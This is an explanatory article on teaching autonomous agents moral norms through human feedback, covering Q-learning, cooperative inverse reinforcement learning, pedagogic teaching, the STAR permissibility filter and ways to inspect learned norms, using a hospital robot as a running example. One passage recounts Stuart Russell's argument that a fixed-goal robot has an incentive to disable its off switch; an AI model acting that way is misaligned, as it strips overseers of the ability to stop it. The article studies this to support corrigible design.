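# Learning machine ethics from human partners and teammates, and finding out what the policy has learned

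## How a machine learns moral conduct from people, and what there is to check

Machine ethics is the study of how to make autonomous systems behave ethically towards people and other machines. The field took shape in the mid-2000s, and for most of its history researchers worked from the top down. They chose a moral theory or a list of duties, wrote it in logic and had the machine consult the result before acting. One advantage of such rules is that a regulator can read them. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) describes two problems with them. Nobody has produced a general definition of "harm" that a robot could apply in any setting, and rules that look sensible individually can contradict each other, so that the robot breaks one whatever it does.

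The alternative is to let the machine learn from the bottom up, from what people do and how they react. It can then pick up preferences that people hold but cannot put into words. The drawback, according to *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025), is that designers have no control over what the agent learns. Much of the recent bottom-up work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) observes that this trend has sidelined the moral philosophy the field used to draw on.

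### Reinforcement learning in outline

Suppose a hospital buys a robot to carry linen and medicines along its wards. At any moment the robot is in some state, which describes where it is, where it has to go and what its camera picks up ahead. It takes an action, such as driving on or stopping by the wall. It then enters a new state and receives a reward, which is a number assigned by a rule called the reward function. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that picks the robot's action in each state. Training is a search for the policy that collects the most reward over time.

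"Over time" matters because an action that costs something now may pay later. Many algorithms therefore keep an estimate called the Q-value. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones. After every step, an algorithm called Q-learning corrects the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

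Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there. The discount γ sets how much future rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how much each experience changes the estimate.

Suppose the robot meets a patient in the corridor. It currently estimates the value of driving on at 3 and of stopping at 2, so it would normally drive on. This time it tries stopping, since a learning agent must sometimes try actions that look worse. A nurse presses a button that gives a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has a value of 4. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5, the term in brackets is 1 + 3.6 − 2 = 2.6, and the value of stopping rises from 2 to 3.3. After one button press, stopping has a higher value than driving on, so the robot will now normally stop.

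The arithmetic does not describe why stopping was right. In a small problem, the algorithm can keep a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. A hospital corridor has too many states for a table, so engineers use a neural network to estimate Q-values from the camera image and other inputs. The network also produces estimates for situations the robot has never encountered, and these depend on which image features the network learned to rely on.

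### What people can tell the machine

The nurse's button is an example of evaluative feedback, a person's approval or disapproval of an action the agent has just taken. She can give this feedback without knowing how to drive the robot. But the robot learns from a press only that the action was acceptable, not whether another would have been better. Designers also have to decide how to interpret a press. In the calculation above, it counted as ordinary reward, though she may have meant to judge the whole manoeuvre.

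She could instead take the controls and give demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning then looks for a reward function under which her driving would be the best available. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an example by Noothigattu and colleagues, who wanted an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The ordinary game awards 200 points for eating a ghost in its "scared" state. From demonstrations of the desired play, the algorithm inferred a reward function that gave eating ghosts a weight of about −0.97, so anyone reading the weights could see the prohibition.

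The nurse can also compare two recordings and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a model that gives the preferred recording the higher score. Chatbot developers rely heavily on this method, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A comparison ranks two runs but doesn't show whether either was good enough, so even if both were near-collisions, the nurse's choice still marks one as better.

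### Whose ethics the agents learn

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) systematically reviewed this work in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*. They searched seven databases for papers that combined "reinforcement learning" with any of eight terms, among them "machine ethics", "robot ethics" and "value alignment", and got 605 hits. They kept papers published before 4 January 2024 and removed duplicates and papers that did not use reinforcement learning for moral decisions. That left 62, which they cut to 48 after a stricter reading for relevance to both fields. They write in the introduction that they analysed 62 papers, but their tables classify about fifty different papers, which fits 48 better.

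One of those tables sorts papers by the person whose ethics the agent is supposed to learn. It has only 17 entries because most of the papers don't specify that person.

| Whose ethics | Papers |
|---|---|
| Designer, developer or researcher | 4 |
| User of the algorithm | 2 |
| Co-operative human | 2 |
| Human expert or demonstrator | 3 |
| Human-machine team | 3 |
| Others, unspecified | 3 |

The rows for the co-operative human and the human-machine team cover people who work alongside the agent while it learns. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, define human-machine teaming as a partnership of people and machines pursuing a shared objective through interaction and communication. They list "human-autonomy teaming" separately, for interdependent work with autonomous agents that have their own roles. Vishwanath and colleagues use one label for both, and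 the difference matters little for machine ethics. In both cases, each member's success depends on what the others do, so the results of the teaching also affect the human teacher.

There are only five papers, and some have little moral content. One of the two under "co-operative human" concerns a robot chef that learns to cook what its owner will like, which Vishwanath and colleagues regard as closer to learning preferences than to learning ethics. In one of the three under "human-machine team", an agent plays Tetris while taking account of a person's wishes about where colours should go. These studies can show that a teaching method works, but not whether it would still work for a norm that people feel strongly about or disagree on.

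The reviewers consider co-operative humans and teammates useful for training, but add that it is also "vital to infer what exactly is learnt by the model" through explanations and interpretations. Few of the papers they surveyed addressed this, and the reviewers do not say how to do it. Their survey of experiments suggests why the matter had received so little attention. Research teams hardly ever shared a test setting, and they generally compared an ethical agent with a baseline that had no ethics. An agent can beat such a baseline by a wide margin while following a norm that nobody meant to teach it.

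### Four things that can come apart

In the hospital example, the nurse wants the robot to give way to patients. For some weeks she approves when it stops for a patient and disapproves when it doesn't. During those weeks the ward is closed to visitors and the nurse stays out of the robot's path, so it meets only patients. Every patient wears a hospital gown, and the robot never encounters a gown that isn't on a patient. By the end, it stops for every patient it meets.

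"Give way to people" and "give way to gowns" both fit everything that happened in training. More weeks of the same training would not help, because both rules lead to the same stops and so to the same approvals. But a robot that gives way to gowns may run into a patient who is walking to the exit in ordinary clothes, and it will stop for a gown that somebody left hanging on a rail.

People who speak loosely of "teaching the robot to give way to patients" treat four separate things as one. The nurse holds the norm that patients come first. The signal she gives is a series of button presses, from which the software infers a reward function or some other model of what she wants. The learned norm is the standard that in fact governs the trained policy's choices. A mismatch can arise at each step from the nurse's norm to the learned one.

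Human feedback can teach a machine a different moral standard from the one intended. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), human raters gave feedback to a self-driving agent that was meant to follow utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best overall outcome. The raters rewarded what looked heroic instead of weighing outcomes, and the agent learned a coherent objective that was wrong by the utilitarian standard. The paper links this to a well-known finding in moral psychology that people judge harm caused by action more harshly than harm caused by inaction. Accuracy recovered when the researchers removed the human feedback.

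They could diagnose the problem because utilitarianism gave them a standard for scoring the agent's decisions. There is no such standard for the nurse's norm. If her presses gradually stop matching what she believes, say because she is more lenient at the end of a shift, the software has no other evidence to correct them. It is also debatable whether the raters or the theory was wrong in the driving study since, according to the paper, the agent learned human ethics as people practise it. Someone who considers raters' reactions better evidence of morality than a theory would call the training a success.

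The gown problem arises when the software infers a reward from the signal. Her approvals are sincere and consistent, but they don't determine whether the software learns "people" or "gowns". That depends on factors unrelated to her, such as which of the two is easier to detect in a camera image.

Even a correct reward function does not determine what the robot will do. The Pac-Man system, for example, had one policy trained on the reward inferred from demonstrations, another trained on ordinary game points, and a third component that chose between the two at each moment. Knoks and Slavkovik report that adjusting this component made Pac-Man either leave the ghosts alone or collect more points. The weight of −0.97 did not change, so a person who read only the inferred reward would have been wrong about how some versions behaved. Other systems produce no separate reward model to read. In the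 Q-learning robot above, the estimate of what the nurse wants is implicit in the network that controls the robot.

### Explanation and interpretability

An explanation is an account of the agent's reward or choices given to a person, such as a robot's screen showing the words "Stopped for patient". Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, or the property of a model that people can read directly. An engineer is doing interpretability work when she examines the network and finds that stopping depends on the part that responds to the pattern of the gown fabric. An explanation for the nurse may include that finding, but the screen could show its message even if nobody had examined the network.

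Usage in the literature is looser. Knoks and Slavkovik quote a survey that defines a system as interpretable if people can understand its operations, either by looking into it or through an explanation it produces. The survey treats justification separately. A justification shows why a decision was good, but may leave out how the system reached it. "Stopped for patient" is a sound justification even when the robot is responding to gowns, because the patient is the reason stopping was right. As an explanation, it lacks faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the behaviour.

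Knoks and Slavkovik draw a parallel with two people who give money to Doctors Without Borders, one because people are dying and the other because most doctors have brown eyes. Both make the same donation, but only the first is responding to something that matters morally. Knoks and Slavkovik also point out that an ordinary reward signal is a single number, so it can represent only one way in which an action is good. The nurse's reward of 1 was for stopping and did not include her reason for approving.

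### Where the views divide

Researchers have proposed four main ways for someone in the nurse's position to shape what the robot learns. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, she and the robot play a game with a shared reward that only she knows, which gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to stay uncertain. In the STAR framework, which comes from research on teams whose members have not trained together, she only marks actions as unacceptable while the robot pursues its task. Other researchers propose storing the norm in a form people can read, so that anyone who looked could at least see a rule that mentions gowns. The most cautious approach leaves the moral decisions to her and has the robot learn to fit its own work around them.

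Researchers hold two views on how to check the result. Some would explain the learned reward to the nurse and measure how closely her understanding matches the reward the robot learned. This lets the nurse, who knows the norm, judge the result, but it works only to the extent that the reward describes what the policy does. Others would examine the policy itself, by studying the network or fitting a surrogate policy, a simple readable model that imitates it. An engineer could then discover the gown's role in the policy without knowing what the nurse had wanted, but would have to ask her whether it was a mistake.

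## The human as a partner who knows the values

The nurse knows what she wants on the ward, and the robot has to learn it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that her driving is optimal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that good teachers don't behave optimally in this sense. Someone who teaches a colleague to make coffee explains the steps, shows where the spare supplies are and lets the colleague try. This takes longer than just making the coffee, so an algorithm that assumes efficient behaviour will draw the wrong conclusions from it.

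In the shared-reward game they proposed instead, the robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, and learning only improves its estimate of what that reward is. If the robot adopted her reward function as its own, it would fetch coffee for itself because she likes coffee.

The strongest argument for this design is the incentives it creates. The nurse gains from teaching and the robot gains from learning, because a better-informed robot earns more of the reward they share. Neither objective has to include teaching or learning explicitly. An uncertain robot also gains from leaving her in charge. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the proposal, contrasted this robot with one that has a fixed instruction to fetch coffee. The coffee robot has an incentive to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch anything once it is off.

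Suppose the ward robot estimates that a shortcut through the patients' day room is equally likely to be worth +6 or −4 to the nurse. Driving through is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision, she lets it go when the value is +6 and stops it when the value is −4, so waiting is worth 3 on average and is the best choice. The advantage disappears if the robot is already certain of the value, and the figure of 3 depends on the nurse judging the case correctly.

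Learning from a human partner is attractive for machine ethics because nobody has to define "harm" or "giving way" before the robot starts work. The partner already holds the norm and supplies it as they work together.

### The game and its solution

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, is a game between a human H and a robot R with these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
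- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ after both have acted
- Θ, the possible values of a reward parameter θ, which only the human observes
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward that both players receive
- P₀(s₀, θ), the starting probabilities of states and parameters, which both players know
- γ, the discount on later rewards

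In the hospital, θ might represent how much a patient's comfort matters compared with avoiding a late delivery. At each step both players see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ^H, aₜ^R; θ).

Finding that pair seems hard because the nurse's best action depends on what the robot will infer from it, which depends on what the robot expects her to do, and so on. For teams in general, where each member has private information that grows over time, the known algorithms take doubly exponential time. But in CIRL the only private information is θ, which never changes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the nurse a rule of the form "if θ is this, do that".

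The game is now a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single agent with an incomplete view of the world. It has |S| × |Θ| hidden states. The robot's belief, the probability b(θ) it assigns to each possible θ, sums up everything useful in the history, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and this belief.

With four human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator still has to choose among 4¹⁰ rules, more than a million, at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor without losing optimality. Because the human has full information, the method can work out her best action separately for each θ. It also drops the assumption that she is perfectly rational.

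All of this describes what the two could achieve if they agreed on a plan before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan, and they leave how two independent players would arrive at one to later work.

### Why an expert performance is a poor lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small example about office supplies to prove that expert behaviour is not always the best teaching. While the robot watches, the human makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

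When θ = 0.49, the human very slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, since one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects expert behaviour infers that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is about four more than the 90 staples.

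The same reasoning shows when teaching is worthwhile. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ) in total, and the mixed route is worth 51. The totals are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. An expert would do so only at exactly 0.5, but the human has a reason to do so over the wider range because the robot assumes it is watching an expert.

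They then tested the idea on a simulated grid. A simulated human steered a robot from the middle of the map for the first half of each run, and the robot drove itself from a random starting point for the second half. Rewards depended on either 3 or 10 features of the map, and the researchers drew 500 sets of reward parameters. The robot always used a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. The human either drove like an expert or chose a route that balanced its own reward against how well the route would inform the robot's algorithm.

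In one illustrated run, the expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. The instructive route also visited a second good area. Over the 500 draws, instructive routes led to better results on all three measures, including the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate rather than the true reward. A follow-up varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be, and the robot lost least at an intermediate setting. A robot that assumes the human acts randomly learns nothing from her route, while one that assumes she acts perfectly can't tell which of the many rewards that would produce the same route is hers.

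These experiments had no human participants. They show that informative driving helps if the human knows how the robot learns, but not whether people drive that way.

### Reading an action as a lesson

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfectly rational human with a model from psychology. Their human is noisily rational, which means that she usually picks good actions, sometimes picks poor ones, and picks an action less often the worse it is:

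P(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ))

Q is the total reward the team can expect after these actions when the robot's belief is b. The number β sets how rational she is. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she comes close to always choosing the best action.

Because Q includes the robot's future help, an action that corrects the robot's mistaken belief has a high Q even if it does nothing for the task. The human is therefore pedagogic, meaning she picks actions partly for what they will teach the robot. The robot is pragmatic, a term from linguistics for a listener who considers why a speaker chose these words over others. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule, b′(θ) ∝ P(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) · b(θ), where P models a human who teaches. It then takes the action with the highest expected Q.

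Q depends on how the robot will update its belief, which in turn depends on Q, so Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, where the human's way of teaching and the robot's way of interpreting it suit each other. They compute it backwards from the end of the task.

In one example, a human cooks with a robot chef. She wants soup, which needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. The robot starts out believing that she wants salad, which needs chopped tomatoes, toasted bread and chopped spinach. Both can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast, so she can't make the soup without it. On the second turn she waits. A literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe, and it fails to work out what she wants. A pragmatic robot takes into account that someone who wanted salad, and wanted the robot to know it, would have added spinach. It infers that she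 wants soup, and the meal succeeds, although the human did the same things in both cases.

With four recipes and a robot that began with no favourite, the simulated teams cooked the right meal this often:

| Rationality of the simulated human | Expert human, literal robot | Teaching human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

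The gains are large, but the simulated human in the right-hand column follows the same formula that the robot uses to interpret her, so the figures measure how much pragmatic reading helps when the robot's model of the human is exactly right.

### When the human was not teaching

A small calculation shows how much depends on that model. Suppose the ward robot considers two values equally likely: the nurse puts the patients' rest first, or she puts punctual deliveries first. It sees her carry linen the long way round and so avoid the day room, where patients are resting. If she puts rest first, she takes the long way with probability 0.7. If she puts deliveries first the probability is still 0.5, because the day room is often too crowded to be quicker. The belief that she puts rest first becomes

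0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.58

Now suppose the robot assumes that she chose the route to teach it something. A teacher who put rest first would almost always go the long way, say with probability 0.9. One who put deliveries first would make a point of cutting through, and would go the long way with probability only 0.2. The same walk now gives

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

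If she was teaching, 0.82 is correct and the literal robot is slow, needing five such walks to become as confident. If instead she puts deliveries first, wasn't thinking about the robot, and went round because the day room was full, the evidence supports only 0.58. Suppose engineers have told the robot to ask whenever its belief is below 0.75. The literal robot then asks her, while the pragmatic one starts making detours she doesn't want. After three long walks in a row, the literal robot's belief is 0.73 and the pragmatic robot's is 0.99. A nurse who favoured deliveries would produce such a run less than 1% of the time if she were teaching, but one time in eight if she were just getting on with her work. With these numbers the error fades over many trips, because each short cut counts heavily in the other direction, but until then the pragmatic robot acts on a belief that is too high.

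In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which of the two mistakes is worse. They proved that in any game with a shared payoff, a pragmatic robot with a literal human never does better than a literal robot with a teaching human. With a teaching human, the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it is defined as the best response to teaching. With a literal robot, a teaching human does at least as well as a literal one, because teaching is defined as improving on literal behaviour with that robot in mind. With a literal human, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one, because it is the best response to literal behaviour. Together, these comparisons show that a pragmatic robot with a literal human does no better than any of the other three pairs.

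They also used recorded behaviour from 60 online participants, who had moved through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or cost two points, which made eight possible reward functions. Some participants simply collected points. The others knew that a learner would watch their route and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. The robots had to guess the reward function from the route.

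As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did badly with people who were not teaching. More surprisingly, it did no better than the literal robot with people who were teaching. It scored slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. It had easily beaten the literal robot with simulated teachers, so the problem was that real teachers differed from the model. Part of the explanation is that the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Even 90% would have beaten the literal robot, so people must depart from the model in other ways too.

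Giving the robot a model that predicted the participants more accurately did not improve its guesses about the values, and Milli and Dragan show that a more accurate model can even make such guesses worse. A model can get better at predicting actions that only one value would produce, which the robot would interpret correctly anyway, while getting worse at predicting the ambiguous actions, where the robot needs help.

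Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend pragmatic robots on different grounds. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and have two left to place, one each. One target shape needs both at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants the first shape and puts her block at the side. A literal robot reasons that this move is certain under her goal and has probability one half under the other, so its belief in her goal rises from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b was 0.25, it rises only to 0.4, and the robot puts its block on top. Placing her block on top would not have helped her, because the robot would then have put its own at the side and completed the second shape. Whenever b is below a third, she can't stop the robot from building the wrong shape, however rational it takes her to be.

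A pragmatic robot treats the side placement as a signal for the goal that needs it most, so it becomes certain of the goal in one step. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in every game where each goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by signalling. They argue that such a robot is easier to correct even when its model of her is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what she does.

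That is an advantage for a person who knows about the signal. But a human who wanted the other shape and wasn't trying to signal would put her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot would then be certain of the wrong goal. The result also holds only in the limit of a fully rational human, and the test on the block example had no human participants. Milli and Dragan's data come from people, so the literal reading looks like the safer default for a ward robot until somebody has studied how nurses behave around it.

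### Keeping track of what the robot believes

Teaching well in this game also takes effort. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of robots that learn from demonstrations, objects that an optimal teacher has to think about both the task and how the robot learns. A good ordinary demonstration could be easier to give. Fisac and colleagues assume the human can compute the robot's belief or infer it from the robot's behaviour, and they treat her errors as part of the noise in her choices.

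They reply that people do this with each other all the time. Milli and Dragan's data give this some support, since participants who knew a learner was watching visited more of the safe colours and looped over safe tiles. But the participants were teaching another person, and most people have a better idea of how a person learns than of how a robot does.

The human and the robot must also agree on what each signal means. Fisac and colleagues describe a human with a red and a blue button and a robot that can fetch a red or a blue object. The blue button can stably mean either object, as long as both sides use the same convention. People tend to converge on the obvious one, where blue means blue. On a hospital ward, it may be less obvious whether a nurse who steps in front of the robot means "stop for patients" or "stop for me".

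One answer is to let the pair learn a convention through repetition. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies assistance games, a newer name for CIRL, with many short rounds. The human's preference may change from round to round, but not in response to the play. The paper gives the first efficient algorithms with a performance guarantee. Over time, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem, are the same.

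The human still has a burden, because she must follow an algorithm too. It mainly requires her to change her habits rarely, so that the assistant, which adapts quickly, can keep up. It is reasonable to ask a nurse to do that, but not to follow the rest of the algorithm. The assistant also sees the reward after every round. In a moral setting, someone would have to score each action correctly, which brings back the problems with the nurse's button.

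In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train a coding assistant on existing text to increase the user's empowerment, meaning the user's ability to bring about the changes they want. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. The method needs no feedback on goals, so the user doesn't have to teach the assistant, but it also produces no estimate of the user's values for anyone to inspect.

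### Taste, ethics and the Golem

Vishwanath and colleagues object that the robot chef learns preferences and not ethics. The objection is fair as a comment on the evidence. The office supplies, the coloured tiles and the blocks have no moral content either.

The objection is weaker against the framework itself, since the mathematics doesn't restrict θ to tastes. Milli and Dragan illustrate their argument with a prohibition, in which a robot watches a person to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. A person who is allowed on the grass and isn't trying to teach the robot will take the pavement half the time. A robot that assumes the person is teaching will see this and wrongly conclude that the grass is forbidden.

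A more serious difficulty is that the game makes the human right by definition, because the shared reward is her reward. If the nurse is impatient with confused patients, the optimal robot learns to be impatient with them too. The patients have the most at stake, but they are not players in the game. This hardly matters with recipes, because the person who chooses the meal also eats it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a version with several humans whose objectives compete, but only as future work.

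The other paper that the review lists under "co-operative human", Slater's *The Golem and the Game of Automation*, has no experiment. It makes an argument about what games like the soup simulation mean, starting from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Wiener often used the Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, as an allegory for the ethical complications of learning machines. Slater connects his early interest in games as a place for machines to learn with present-day reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also open with Wiener, quoting his warning that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really desire. They propose leaving the specific purpose out and building machines that converge on the right one.

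### From a handful of goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

Until recently, researchers had solved these games only for about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the building game Minecraft in which the human sees the plan of a house and the assistant doesn't. The grid measures 11 × 10 × 10 with ten types of block, which allows about 10⁴⁰⁰ goals and more than 20,000 actions. Both players earn a point for each correct block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

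A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The simulated human needed 203 actions with its help and 200 alone. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One network has four outputs: a choice of action, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the human's next action, and a probability for each type of block at each place in the grid. The last output is the assistant's belief over θ in readable form. During training, a search procedure uses the predictions to simulate possible futures and pick actions. With this assistant, the simulated human needed 158 actions, and the assistant built 27% of the house.

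Laidlaw and colleagues also addressed the problem of the wrong human model by comparing eight models of human players. Those that assumed near-optimal building predicted real players badly and finished houses much too fast. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a hybrid that plans ahead while staying close to the imitated behaviour. Participants rated the resulting assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. They particularly liked that when they corrected the assistant by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others.

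This answers the objection that the games are too hard to solve at any realistic size. It does not address the objection about ethics, because the hidden parameter is a floor plan and each block is either right or wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch how the approach would work for language models: chat messages would be the actions, a description of the user's task would be the hidden parameter, and a second model would evaluate whether the task was done.

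Such an assistant would need to be good at inferring what a user has not told it. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tested this with planning problems in which the robot was given only some of the human's goals. The strongest model, Qwen, found 75% of the hidden goals in a problem about rovers. The weakest result was Gemma's 30% in a problem about satellites. An answer counted as correct only if it listed every goal and nothing else, so a model could find most of the goals and still get many answers wrong.

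### What someone can check

Unlike the button-trained robot, a CIRL robot has a list of the values its human partner might hold, with a probability for each. An engineer can read "rest first, 0.82" before the robot disturbs anyone, and can distinguish an uncertain estimate from a confident but wrong one. In the Minecraft game, the engineer could compare the predicted blocks with the plan while the house was being built. The nurse could compare the estimate with her own values if someone put it into terms she understood, which is a separate research problem.

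To interpret the number, a checker needs to know what the robot assumed about the human. The same walk round the day room gave 0.58 or 0.82, depending on whether the robot assumed the walk was meant to teach it.

The belief also covers only the values that designers listed in Θ. If Θ contains "give way to patients" and "give way to nobody", the robot that responds to gowns may report near-certainty in the first, because "give way to gowns" was not an option. Adding it would help only if it predicted different behaviour from the nurse than "give way to patients" does, since values that predict the same actions keep their initial odds relative to each other.

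The belief also need not drive the robot's actions. In an exactly solved game, the belief and the current state are enough to determine the best action. AssistanceZero is an approximation, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that after training it worked just as well without search, taking actions directly from the network's action output. The predicted house plan then plays no part in choosing the next block. The two outputs come from the same network and will usually agree, but the plan is only a prediction made alongside the behaviour, so an engineer would have to examine the policy itself to find out what produced that behaviour.

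## The human as a teammate who marks what is unacceptable

Other people on the ward have norms too. Staff on one ward may let a robot overtake a slow patient if there is plenty of room, while staff on the next find this rude at any distance. Nobody has written either rule down, and both can change when new staff arrive. Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2019), in *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, treat such norms as specific to a team. The team's members already know them, so they can teach a robot by reacting when it breaks one.

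The setting is ad hoc teamwork, in which agents have to cooperate without having planned or trained together. Alkoby and colleagues assume that people have specified the task correctly, but not which ways of doing it are acceptable. They point out that an agent can reach a good state by unacceptable means, such as getting a million dollars by stealing it. A designer who only lists forbidden states would not rule out the theft, because having a million dollars is not wrong in itself.

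### Predicting approval

Their framework, STAR (Socially Training Agents via Reinforcement), extends TAMER, a method Knox and Stone (2008) introduced for training an agent by hand. The Q-learning robot described earlier treated the nurse's button press as one reward among many and added the estimated value of what came next. TAMER treats the press as a judgement of the action together with its consequences. When the nurse disapproves of the robot turning towards the day room, she does so because she expects it to disturb the patients there.

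The agent therefore only has to predict her feedback. It keeps a model Ĥ(s, a) of the feedback she would give to action a in state s, and it picks the action with the highest prediction. In the simplest version, feedback h changes the model like this:

new Ĥ(s, a) = Ĥ(s, a) + α × [ h − Ĥ(s, a) ]

Suppose the robot meets a patient and predicts 0.5 for driving on and 0.2 for stopping. It drives on, and the nurse presses a button worth −1. With α at 0.5, the prediction for driving on falls to −0.25, so the robot stops next time. People press a moment late, so TAMER divides the credit for each press among the most recent actions.

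An agent that added up future approval could get more praise by creating occasions for it, such as approaching patients just to stop for them. A TAMER agent has no such incentive because it doesn't look ahead. It also learns quickly. Knox and Stone's agents cleared more than 50 lines of Tetris on average by their third game, about ten times faster than the best agents that learned without a trainer. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) told trainers in a later experiment to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training.

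But TAMER has only one kind of feedback. If the nurse disapproves, the robot can't tell whether its move was clumsy or rude.

### A second channel

STAR gives her another channel for actions that are unacceptable however well they work. The framework assumes that the human judges actions with two functions:

- H_e(s, a), a number for how effective action a is in state s
- H_s(s, a), which is 1 if the action is permissible and 0 if it is not

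The agent learns one model of how effective actions are and another of whether they are permissible. One part of the program proposes the action with the highest predicted effectiveness, and a "social filter" checks it against the permissibility model. If the filter rejects the action, the program proposes the next most effective one until one passes.

Suppose the ward robot is carrying linen behind a slow patient. It can squeeze past, take a longer corridor or wait. The nurse considers squeezing past unacceptable. The last two columns of the table show what happens if she has only one channel. In that case, a permissible action adds 1 or 2 points to the effectiveness score, and an unacceptable one subtracts the same amount.

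| Action | Effectiveness | Permissible? | Blended, ±1 | Blended, ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 4 | No | 3 | 2 |
| Longer corridor | 1 | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| Wait | −1 | Yes | 0 | 1 |

With separate channels, the robot first considers squeezing past, rejects it and takes the longer corridor. With blended feedback and a weight of 1, it squeezes past. A weight of 2 prevents this until a delivery is urgent enough to make squeezing past worth 6, which gives it a blended score of 4. Whatever the weight, a large enough gain in effectiveness can outweigh the nurse's objection, whereas with the filter the robot takes the longer corridor however urgent the delivery is.

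Separate channels also make it easier to check what the robot has learned. An engineer can query the permissibility model about an action the robot has never taken, and the answer matters because the filter uses that model for every choice. A blended score is ambiguous, since a polite detour and a rude but efficient route could both score 2. The filter can still learn the wrong norm. For example, if the robot was trained only on patients in gowns, its filter may have learned to protect gowns rather than patients.

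Each action that passes the filter also becomes a training example of the most effective permissible action. If the filter lets a rude action through and nobody objects, the robot may treat the lack of objection as confirmation that the action is permissible.

Alkoby and colleagues assume that every action is clearly permissible or clearly unacceptable, that every state offers at least one permissible action, and that the human members of a team agree. They have in mind norms like the driving customs of a particular city. The agent doesn't judge the team's norms. The researchers exclude actions that could cause real harm, which they think the law should forbid outright, and dilemmas in which people don't know what they want.

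### Tetris with manners

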